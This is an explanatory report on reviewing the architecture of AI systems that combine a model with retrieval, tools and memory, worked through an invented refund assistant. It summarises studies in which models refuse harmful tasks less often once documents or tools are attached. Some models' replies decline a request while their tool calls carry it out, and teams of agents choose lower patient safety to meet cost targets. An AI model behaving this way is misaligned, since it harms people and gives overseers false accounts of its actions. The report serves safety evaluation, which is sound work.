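# Architecture review of AI systems that combine a model, retrieval and tools

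## What a composed AI system is and what an architecture review decides

A composed AI system, also called a compound AI system, is software that combines a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives) with other parts. These typically include a search function that fetches documents, tools that act on other systems, a store of notes, and ordinary code that connects everything. An architecture review systematically examines the system's design and behaviour, and ends in a decision to approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

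A language model by itself produces only text. The parts around the model determine whether that text appears as a paragraph on a screen or triggers a payment from a company's account, and those parts differ between companies even when they use the same model. An organisation can therefore know a good deal about its model and still have most of the architecture review decision left to make.

Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term "compound AI systems" to a 2024 Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues. The post described a trend in which better results increasingly came from systems with several parts rather than from single models. Chen and colleagues attribute the trend to the weaknesses of a model on its own, which produces fluent falsehoods, lacks information about events after its training,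 and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. They write a compound system as $f(L, C, D)$, where $L$ is the set of language models, $C$ the set of other components and $D$ the design that connects them. The formula is mostly notation, but it usefully separates the design from the parts. Two teams can use the same models and components to build different systems, one that drafts refunds for staff and another that issues them. A reviewer who has inspected every item in $L$ and $C$ therefore still has to inspect $D$.

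How common such systems are depends on what is counted. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some AI technology and 18% used large language models. It gave no separate figure for agents, the composed systems in which the model chooses some of the steps towards a goal. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above a billion dollars said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations was unchanged at 22%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that agent deployment in 2025 was still in single digits across nearly all business functions. The last two findings are compatible because McKinsey's figure covers agents in one or more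 functions, so a company with one agent in its IT department counts in full even if its other functions have none. None of these surveys counts composed systems as such, but they are presumably a good deal more common than agents, since a chatbot with a document search already qualifies.

### One request, followed through a system

From here on, the example is a refund assistant at an invented retailer. Its design is ordinary. *Building effective agents*, by the model developer Anthropic, describes customer support as a natural use for agents, with tools that fetch order history and help articles, and with refunds among the actions. The assistant retrieves text from two collections, the retailer's refund policies and its past support tickets. The tickets include whatever customers typed, so customers can put text into that collection. The assistant also has four tools, which read order records,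 send email, write notes on customers, and issue refunds. Only refunds above £200 need approval from a member of staff.

Suppose a customer writes that a £64 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The message goes first to the orchestrator, the code that decides which component runs next and passes data between components. The orchestrator then assembles the text the model will read, starting with the system prompt, the instructions in which the retailer's developers set out the assistant's role, its tone and when a refund is due.

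Next comes retrieval, which means fetching documents or records at run time and placing them in the text the model reads. In the usual design, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the developers have already cut the documents into chunks and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The retriever does the same to the customer's message. It then picks the $k$ chunks whose vectors $d$ point most nearly in the same direction as the message's vector $q$, by the measure

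$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

For the kettle, this might return the policy clause on damaged goods and four old tickets about broken kettles. The measure captures only similarity, so a policy that the retailer withdrew last year can score as high as the one in force.

The orchestrator also adds information from the system's memory, which holds what the system stored in earlier sessions. In this example, the memory contains a note that the same customer reported a broken toaster in March.

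The model first runs at this point. It reads one long text containing the developers' rules, the policy clause, other customers' tickets, the note and the new message, in that order, and produces a continuation. In this case the continuation is a request to use a tool, a function the model can call to read from or act on another system. The request is text in a fixed format that includes the name of the order-lookup tool and an order number. Because the model has no direct access to the database, the orchestrator checks the format, runs the query and appends the order record to the text. The model then runs again.

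This time the model requests a refund of £64. Before any money moves, the request goes through a guardrail, a check that can block or alter an input, a tool call or an output. This one is a few lines of code that compare the amount with £200. Other guardrails are models that screen text for abuse or policy breaches, and they make mistakes. The £64 request passes, and the refund tool runs. The model then requests an email to the customer and a new note ("kettle refunded"), which later runs will read. The trace is the full record of the run, including its prompts, retrieved text, tool calls, results and final output.

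Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, puts the same cycle into symbols. In slightly simplified notation, at step $t$ the system observes its environment $E$ (here the customer's message, the order database and the payment system), looks things up in memory $M$, proposes an action, checks it, carries it out and updates its memory:

$$o_t = \mathrm{observe}(E_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{lookup}(M_t, o_t)$$

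$$p_t \sim \pi(o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{check}(p_t, V)$$

$$E_{t+1} = \mathrm{execute}(a_t, T, E_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathrm{update}(M_t, o_t, a_t, E_{t+1})$$

The model is $\pi_\theta$, the guardrails are $V$ and the tools are $T$; Xu counts document retrieval as part of $M$. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its proposal $p_t$ from a probability distribution, so the system may handle the same complaint about the same kettle differently tomorrow. A reviewer who has watched one good run has therefore seen only one of the possible outcomes. The update of $M$ carries something from each run into the next, so a note from March may cause a bad refund in June.

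What the model writes may not match what happened. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked." The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund assistant, the payment records show the outcome, not the email to the customer.

Teams' documents use different terms for all this. Anthropic calls the code that lets a model act as an agent an "agent harness" or "scaffold", which is close to the orchestrator as defined above. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how such terms blur as people reuse them. Anthropic also uses "orchestrator" for a central model that splits a task among other models. In this report, "orchestrator" always means the code.

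### Action space, autonomy, and who chooses the steps

The action space of a system is the set of actions it is technically able to take through its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the system decides for itself how to pursue a goal, without a person or a fixed procedure settling the steps. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance, makes the same distinction, which is useful because the two vary independently. For example, a research assistant that plans its own searches but has read-only access has high autonomy and a small action space, while a payroll script can empty the company's bank account despite having no autonomy.

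An instruction can change how the model usually behaves, but it doesn't change the action space. Suppose the developers tell the refund assistant in its prompt to refund only damaged or missing goods. The model will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but the refund tool still accepts any request up to £200, with or without a reason. To shrink the action space, someone has to change the tool or its permissions, for instance by making the tool reject any refund without a damage report on file.

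Autonomy depends largely on whether the system is a fixed workflow or an agent. In Anthropic's definition, a workflow runs models and tools along code paths that the developers wrote in advance, while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. The retailer could have built its assistant as a workflow that looks up the order, fetches the policy, asks the model for a yes or no, pays or declines, and sends the email. It built an agent instead, so the model decides which of the four tools to call, in what order, and when to stop. Both versions can have the same action space, but the workflow has only a handful of paths, and a reviewer can walk through each one. An agent with four tools and a limit of ten steps has $4^{10}$, or roughly a million, possible ten-step sequences, even before counting the different inputs to each call. That is too many to review one by one, so the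 reviewer has to examine the actions and the conditions under which code permits them, and check only a sample of the paths.

Most agents in use have less autonomy than the word "agent" suggests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built structured workflows with some freedom inside each step. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, and the model works on its own only within each task. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed let its agent explore without constraint, and only in an isolated test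 environment. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The data are also a year old, so the limits on steps may well have loosened since.

The refund assistant is a harder case than many. In the survey, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data, and the teams interviewed said they got security mostly as a by-product of design choices such as read-only access. The refund assistant reads confidential data too, but it also sends email and pays out money, so its owners cannot rely on read-only access for security.

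### What the review decides, and who decides it

An architecture review needs a named owner who can stop the launch and who answers for the result. The owner need not be the reviewer. At the retailer, a security architect from outside the building team might examine the system, while the director of customer operations, whose budget pays for wrong refunds, decides. A conditional approval might let the assistant go live with a £50 limit for the first month. Reviewers can use methods such as AgentArcEval, which evaluates an agent's architecture against scenarios, but someone still has to weigh the findings.

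Some organisations leave that weighing to software. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. In it, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let certain changes go live on automated evaluation results alone, or were building towards that within a year. The figure had been 75% in July. The fall is probably partly due to differences in who responded, but even at 56% the practice or plan is widespread. When changes go live this way, the only human decision is the choice of pass mark, which someone may have made months earlier with a different system in mind. It is also not obvious that the builders should own the decision by default. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners for their top development priority, 38% chose core technical performance and 3% chose governance.

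Several other activities are closely related to an architecture review, and organisations sometimes use one of them instead. They differ in what they examine and what they can stop. The table shows the usual division, though job titles and local rules shift the boundaries.

| Activity | What it examines | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A model's answers on a set of tasks | The choice of that model or version |
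| Code review | A proposed change to source code | The merging of that change |
| Penetration test | Whether attackers can get in, within an agreed scope and time | Nothing directly; the findings go to someone who can |
| Impact assessment | Effects on people, their rights and their data | The intended use, where law or policy gives the assessment that force |
| Audit | Evidence that an organisation followed its rules, usually after the fact | Certification, or continued operation |
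| Architecture review | The parts, their connections and permissions, and the behaviour of the whole | The launch, or a change to a live system |

An architecture review should examine what follows from connecting components, such as when the refund assistant is allowed to search past tickets. Text that any customer can write then reaches a model that can issue refunds. The other checks did their jobs, but none was meant to cover this connection. The model was evaluated before anyone thought of tickets. The code review covered a dozen correct lines that add a second collection to the retriever. The penetration test of the retailer's website covered ways to bypass the login, which a customer doesn't need to do to open a ticket. The impact assessment accurately lists customer correspondence among the data the assistant processes. An audit might cover the connection next year.

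### When the review happens and what the reviewer needs first

The review happens at three points: during design, before launch and after a change. During design, the reviewer can examine only plans, but changes are easy to make; dropping the email tool takes an afternoon's discussion. Before launch, the reviewer can examine behaviour as well as design, and the owner decides whether the system goes live. Changes that need review include some that look like maintenance, such as a new model version. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and surrounding code become tied to a particular model's behaviour and that a newer model can break a working system, so some teams run the old model alongside the new one. New tools, document collections and permissions also need review.

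Before starting, the reviewer should have six things in hand.

- A component inventory with versions. For the refund assistant this covers the model and its exact version, the separate model that turns text into vectors, the two document collections with the dates of their last update, the tools, the guardrails and the release of the orchestrator's code. "Latest" is not a version, because it will mean something else next month.
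- A data-flow diagram, which shows where each piece of text comes from and where it goes. It should mark every trust boundary, a point at which data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. One such boundary lies between the ticket collection and the model.
- A permission table with a row for each tool: what it can read, what it can change, whose credentials it uses, what limit the code enforces and who has to approve. The row for refunds would show write access to the payment system, a limit of £200 per refund without approval, and staff approval above it. The reviewer takes the action space from this table and never from the prompt.
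- The prompts, in the form in which the model receives them. Anthropic warns that software frameworks for agents can obscure the underlying prompts, and that wrong assumptions about what lies beneath them are a common source of error. A template from the code repository is therefore not quite enough. The reviewer wants the assembled text from a real run, with retrieved passages and notes in place.
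- Sample traces, including runs in which the assistant refused, failed or handed over to staff. Next to each trace should stand the state of the payment records afterwards.
- Test results for the assembled system. Xu's advice is to evaluate an agent as a system and not as a model, and to report cost, completeness of traces, robustness and safety violations alongside the success rate.

At the design stage, the traces and test results do not exist, and the reviewer works from drafts of the rest. Before launch they should exist, but the test results are often thin. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of benchmark tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. All of that evidence arrives after people have begun to use the system, too late to inform the launch decision.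 A reviewer with thin test results can ask the team to build a test set first, or can recommend a small launch with a low refund limit. A missing permission table is more serious, because without one nobody can tell the owner what the system is able to do. The review should wait until someone can.

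## What a model's own test results show about the system built on it

A team with few test results for its own system can usually find plenty for its model. Developers publish them in a system card (sometimes called a "model card"), which describes how they tested the model and what they found. The retailer's team might attach this card to its request for approval and highlight the page reporting that the model refuses nearly every harmful request. The reviewer then has to decide how much of that page applies to the refund assistant. Writers on AI have argued over this question since at least 2024, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 now provide much of the answer.

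### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions about a model without knowing the setting in which it will run. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email gets someone to open a harmful link or attachment. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. The harm in a phishing email lies in the linked page or the attachment. The text, perhaps a reminder about an urgent deadline, could come from any colleague.
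2. The model that writes the text does not see the page or the attachment, and the attacker can make sure that it never does.
3. The model therefore has no way to tell the phishing email from an ordinary one. It can write both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both would block marketing and a great deal of other legitimate work.
5. The main defences against this kind of misuse therefore have to sit outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

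Better training would not fix this, because the attacker leaves out the part that makes the request malicious and so does not need to trick the model into breaking a rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title. They write mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes). They exempt content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but later withdrew it in a footnote. A model can't determine whether the person in an image consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images or none. Many developers make their models refuse them all, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

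So missing context does not by itself rule out a defence inside the model. The cost of a blanket refusal matters too. Suppose a share $p$ of some kind of request is malicious, refusing a malicious request prevents harm $h$, and refusing a legitimate one loses benefit $b$. Refusing them all is then worthwhile when

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,b.$$

For ordinary emails, $p$ is small, and $h$ is also small because an attacker can write the email by hand. For intimate images, many developers evidently judge that $b$ is small enough to change the decision.

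Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He argued that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models is useful, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The remaining disagreement is about particular cases, and two hard ones show where each side is right.

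The first is a dangerous capability that comes with the model wherever it runs. Suppose the refund assistant's model is good at breaking into computer networks. The retailer has no use for this, but anyone with access to the chat window can ask for it. O'Keefe's position fits this case better because the developer can train the model once to refuse such requests, whereas thousands of customers would each have to build a filter, and many would not. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of such capabilities.

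However, a test that finds a dangerous capability in a model is a warning about every system built on it, while a test that doesn't find one doesn't rule it out in any of them, because tools and surrounding code can add capability. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) found that GPT-5.2 answered 62% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly on its own and 70% inside Biomni, a biomedical research agent. The difference is only four questions out of 50, but people build such agents to add capability.

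In the second case, the refund assistant writes a polite email that confirms a customer's name, address and refund. This is good service if the email goes to the customer, but the same email sent to anyone else leaks personal data. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right here. The retailer is better placed than potential phishing victims because its order records contain the missing context. A line of code that compares the recipient's email address with the one on the order can stop the leak, which refusal training could not do.

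### Why auditing the parts is not enough

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) explain why it is hard to establish a system's safety by checking each part in turn. They describe an AI product as the end of a supply chain, in which one company may provide the model, another host it and a third add guardrails and documents. They call the way effects build up along this chain a cascade, and they identify three features of such chains that make auditing difficult.

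Non-modularity means that a combination of components can have effects that no component has alone. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with blended soup. An inspector can't separate its ingredients as they could a salad's, and sometimes only the combination tastes wrong. Similarly, a system might issue a bad refund only if a misleading old ticket, a vague policy clause and a model that tends to agree with users are all present, in which case no single part is at fault.

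These systems are opaque because each company sees only the components it manages, and typically nobody sees them all. The retailer can read its own orchestrator's code but not the filters that its model provider applies. Downloading a model with public weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) helps only partly, since the services around it can stay hidden. An auditor can treat the whole product as a black box, which requires no access to the components, but then sees outcomes without learning their causes.

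The third feature, dynamism, means that the chain changes as it runs. A moderation service may send flagged and unflagged messages down different paths. An agent assembles part of the chain during the run by choosing its tools.

Neumann and Singh sort the changes that components make into five kinds of transformation. Each has a counterpart in the refund assistant.

- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities, as the retriever and the four tools do.
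- Behavioural transformations change how the model processes what it reads. The system prompt does this, and so does any extra training.
- End-user contextual transformations bring in facts about the individual user, such as the note about the broken toaster.
- Restrictive transformations remove or suppress something. Content filters are the usual example, along with the model's own refusals.
- Presentational transformations change the format, for instance through a template for emails.

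These transformations can reinforce or undo each other. If the system prompt requires a warning about return deadlines and the email template cuts everything after 80 words, the template may remove the warning even though both rules work as written.

Their longer example is a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and a database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service uses this information to predict a mental health crisis, so the system produces a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply based on that plan. The remark about a stressful day is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Testing the language model would not have revealed the problem, because its reply suited the plan it received. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such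 chains go wrong. Measuring that requires comparing the same model inside and outside a system.

### Adding documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared the safety of models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. The Bloomberg study put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered each question once on its own and once with five paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from English Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

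The natural suspicion is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful answers. An and colleagues checked, and found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets. With those sets, Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time, and with the safe sets 7.9% of the time. Together these give

$$0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315 \approx 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092,$$

so about four-fifths of the unsafe answers came with safe documents. In some of them the model put harmless material to bad use, as when it turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added knowledge from its training that it had withheld when asked directly.

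The prompt with documents also told the model to answer from them, so part of the rise may come from that instruction. This matters little for a reviewer, since real systems contain similar instructions, but it means the comparison doesn't show what a team should fix. The models are also old, and one of the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave unsafe answers only 0.7% of the time with safe documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more tightly. It gave five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the document contained the answer. With documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, three models were at or below their no-document rate of unsafe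 answers, one was slightly above it, and only Qwen-2.5-7B clearly got worse. The models behaved most safely with random documents, so extra length alone does not explain the effect.

The Bloomberg result thus holds for some models but not others, and tests of the model alone do not reliably show which. An and colleagues concluded that the model that is safest alone will probably also be the safest with retrieval. In the later study, the two safest models kept their ranks, but Qwen fell from third of five to last.

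### Adding tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled measurement of refusals with tools. It tested eight open-weight models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set that pairs each task with tools that could carry it out. The models were tested under several conditions. In one, the model had no tools and answered in prose. In another, it could see the tools but was still told to answer in prose, and in a third, it was told to act. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each model refused.

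| Model | No tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |

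Every model refused less with tools, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Much of the drop came as soon as the models could see the tools. A model's refusal rate without tools is also a poor predictor of its rate with them. The two Qwen3 models had almost the same rate without tools, but the larger one's rate was 24 points lower when both had tools.

A simple read-out of the models' internal activity could still separate harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, so the models had apparently not lost the relevant information. However, a request had to register as more harmful than it did without tools before they refused it. The direction of the results is more certain than their exact sizes. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judging model to score the prose answers and software to detect the tool calls, and they acknowledge that differences in wording and scoring may account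 for part of the gap. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had already refused in chat. When they gave the same model tools and matching requests, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The model with the lowest figure, Command R 7B, made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for one model but only from 63% to 39% for another. Reading the replies would not catch all such cases, because Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found responses in which the text declined a request while the tool call carried it out. Across six models, 219 of these responses remained even with safety reminders in the prompt.

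Most of these models are small. Frontier models do better, but their results still differ between the model alone and the system built on it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. Lee and colleagues placed four GPT models inside five science agents and sent them 50 harmful chemistry requests. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of plainly worded requests on its own and 72% inside one agent, DrugAgent, while the newer GPT-6-Luna's rate did not change in that agent. Under an attack that rewrites each request based on the model's earlier replies, GPT-6-Luna complied with 2% on its own and 8% to 30% inside the five agents. Some combinations of model and agent were safer than the model alone. Lee and colleagues do not know which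 parts of the agents cause the changes.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects. The study fixed its analysis plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Two of the three scaffolds (the surrounding code that calls the model) changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question into pieces and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options. These averages combine gains and losses across models. On the flattery test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

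The two sets of findings are probably compatible. In Gringras's tests, the model had to give answers and had no harmful action available to it. Extra code around a model may have little effect in itself but a good deal more when it changes what the model reads or lets it take actions, and the refund assistant's code does both.

### Several agents instead of one

The refund assistant is a single agent, but its next version might divide the work, with one agent checking policy, another reading tickets and a third paying refunds. All three could run on the same approved model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a division by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers.

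In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each already costs $1,445 a patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared their choices over about 30 runs of each arrangement.

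The teams chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result on one task or from one model therefore gives little assurance about another task or another model in the same family.

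Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules and were less likely to run the assembled program on real data or to fix the harm when they saw it. Once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fits the recommender task less well, and it relies on another model's labelling of the transcripts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

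*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each act for a different person, as would happen if customers sent their own agents to the retailer. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator serving everyone, in four settings where people shared something scarce. When the agents shared a computing budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In a fully booked clinic, the team both found urgent patients an appointment in time and rebooked the patients they displaced in 70.5% of cases, while the coordinator did so in 84.3%.

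The models could handle the individual requests, so the shortfall came mainly from coordination. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message each other did better than agents that could message each other. Explicit booking instructions raised the team's success rate there to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Different fixes worked in the other settings. A reviewer should therefore treat a move from one agent to several as a new design, even if the model stays the same.

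### Reading the system card in a review

The most useful results in a system card are the model's failures. An and colleagues found that many of the questions that drew unsafe answers from a model on its own still did so when the model was also given documents. If the developer reports that the model tends to give in to persistent users, the reviewer should expect the refund assistant to do the same and ask for a test in which a customer demands a refund six times.

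Good results should be read alongside their test conditions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise. Gringras reports that developers obtain the safety benchmark scores in model cards by calling the model directly, and that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can move such scores by about 5 to 20 points. For each result the team relies on, the reviewer should note the model version, system prompt, tools, number of attempts and scoring method. Results from tests with tools are closer to what the reviewer needs, though the developer's tools were not the retailer's. The model card can help the team draw up a shortlist, but the Qwen3 results show why the team should not choose between two similar models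 on their chat refusals.

The team then has to repeat some tests in the assembled system. For the refund assistant, these include harmful requests with all four tools attached and with real policies and tickets in the text. The score should depend on what the tools received, regardless of the reply to the customer. The test should also include legitimate requests, because otherwise a system that rarely does anything will look safe. Lee and colleagues also recommend running the same requests on the bare model, so that the team can tell whether a weakness came from the model or from what the team added.

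The card also has to describe the model that will actually run, and the reviewer should check three things about it.

- **The exact version.** The version in the card and the one in the component inventory should match, including any date in the name. The reviewer should also ask whether the host serves a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, since the developer may have tested only the full one.
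- **The system prompt.** Gupta and colleagues' results show that its wording can change how often a model acts on a harmful request, so the team should test with the prompt that will go live. The model's provider or host may add instructions of its own, and vendors differ in how much of this they disclose.
- **Routing and fallback models.** Some systems send easy requests to a cheaper model, or switch to another model when the main one is unavailable. Each of these models needs its own tests with the retailer's tools, and the trace should record which one handled each request. If the team has tested only one model, the assistant should hand customers over to staff when that model is down.

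## How failures compound across components

Suppose the retailer's team repeats its tests in the assembled system and measures the success rate of each step of an ordinary refund. The retriever returns the right policy clause in 95% of runs. When it does, the model reads the clause correctly 97% of the time. After a correct reading, the model requests the right tool call 98% of the time, and the tool then works 99% of the time. A reviewer would probably find each of these made-up rates acceptable on its own, but multiplied together they give a success rate of about 89%, so more than one request in ten goes wrong.

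### Multiplying the steps

Reliability engineers call this arrangement a series system. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines it as a system that fails when any one of its units fails before the mission is complete, so success requires every unit to succeed. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole system succeeds with probability

$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

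For the refund assistant this gives

$$0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.894.$$

The remaining 10.6% consists of 5.0 percentage points of wrong policies, 2.9 of misreadings, 1.8 of wrong tool calls and 0.9 of tool faults. The wrong policies and misreadings, about three-quarters of the failures, arise before the model tries to act and produce no error message.

The formula assumes that every step is necessary and that no later step repairs a mistake. It also assumes a fixed number of steps, which holds for a workflow but not for an agent. At 99% per step, a ten-step run succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step run 37% of the time, so an agent that takes extra steps is less reliable even if no single step gets worse.

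The third assumption is that the steps fail independently. ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* notes that simple multiplication doesn't work when one component's failure makes another's more likely. The formula is still exact if each rate is measured only on runs where the earlier steps succeeded, which is why the 97% above applies only to runs with the right clause. Teams often have a different kind of rate, such as a reading score from a separate test on tidy documents.

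Dependence between the steps matters less than one might expect, provided that the failure rates come from the live system. If the four steps fail in 5%, 3%, 2% and 1% of all runs, the share of runs with at least one failure must be between 5%, the largest rate, and 11%, the sum. Multiplying the success rates, which assumes the steps fail independently, gives a failure rate of about 10.6%, already close to the maximum. The serious mistakes come from using rates that don't hold in the assembled system and from relying on a backup that fails at the same time as the component it backs up.

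### Errors that the system corrects and errors that spread

Multiplying the components' success rates underestimates the system's success rate when the system corrects some of its errors. Recovery means returning to a correct state after a failure, for example by retrying, undoing an action or handing the case to staff. Suppose half of the wrong tool calls are malformed, so the orchestrator rejects them and the model tries again. The orchestrator also repeats any call that fails because of a tool fault. If second attempts succeed as often as first ones, the success rate rises from 98% to about 99% for the tool-call step, from 99% to 99.99% for the tool itself, and from 89.4% to 91.2% for the whole system.

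Retries bring a small gain because they help only with failures that code can detect. A retry may also pay the customer twice if the payment went through but the confirmation was lost. If the payment service is down for an hour, a retry during that hour fails for the same reason as the first attempt.

Multiplying the steps' success rates overestimates the system's success rate when problems in one step make later steps less likely to succeed. For example, the retriever might return the right clause with four irrelevant tickets in a fifth of runs, and the model's reading accuracy might drop to 85% in those runs. Average reading accuracy would then be 94.6%, and the system would succeed 87.2% of the time. The retriever's own score would not change, because it still returned the right clause.

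Errors can also carry over from one run to the next through memory. Let $f_t$ be the probability that a customer's $t$-th request goes wrong, $q$ the failure rate after a good run and $r$ the failure rate after a bad one, which left a misleading note. Then

$$f_{t+1} = q(1 - f_t) + r f_t.$$

Failures can also cascade from one request to the next. With $q = 10.6\%$ and $r = 50\%$, the failure rate rises from 10.6% on the first request to 14.8% on the second and 16.4% on the third, and it settles at 17.5%. A launch test with only new customers would show the 10.6% rate.

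### A checker that reads the same wrong policy

The obvious remedy is a checker, a second model that reads each proposed refund next to the policy and blocks the ones that look wrong. Suppose it caught 70% of errors in the team's trials. If it catches every kind of error equally well, the errors that get past it fall to

$$0.30 \times 10.6\% \approx 3.2\%.$$

However, the orchestrator gives the checker the same policy text that it gave the first model. If that text is last year's withdrawn policy, a refund that follows it looks perfectly correct. The checker then misses all the retrieval errors and catches 70% of the rest, which leaves

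$$5.0\% + 0.30 \times 5.6\% \approx 6.7\%.$$

That is more than twice as many wrong outcomes with the same checker, whose real catch rate is 37%. The trials could easily have missed this if their test cases paired wrong refunds with the correct policy, because the checker would never have been given a wrong policy to read.

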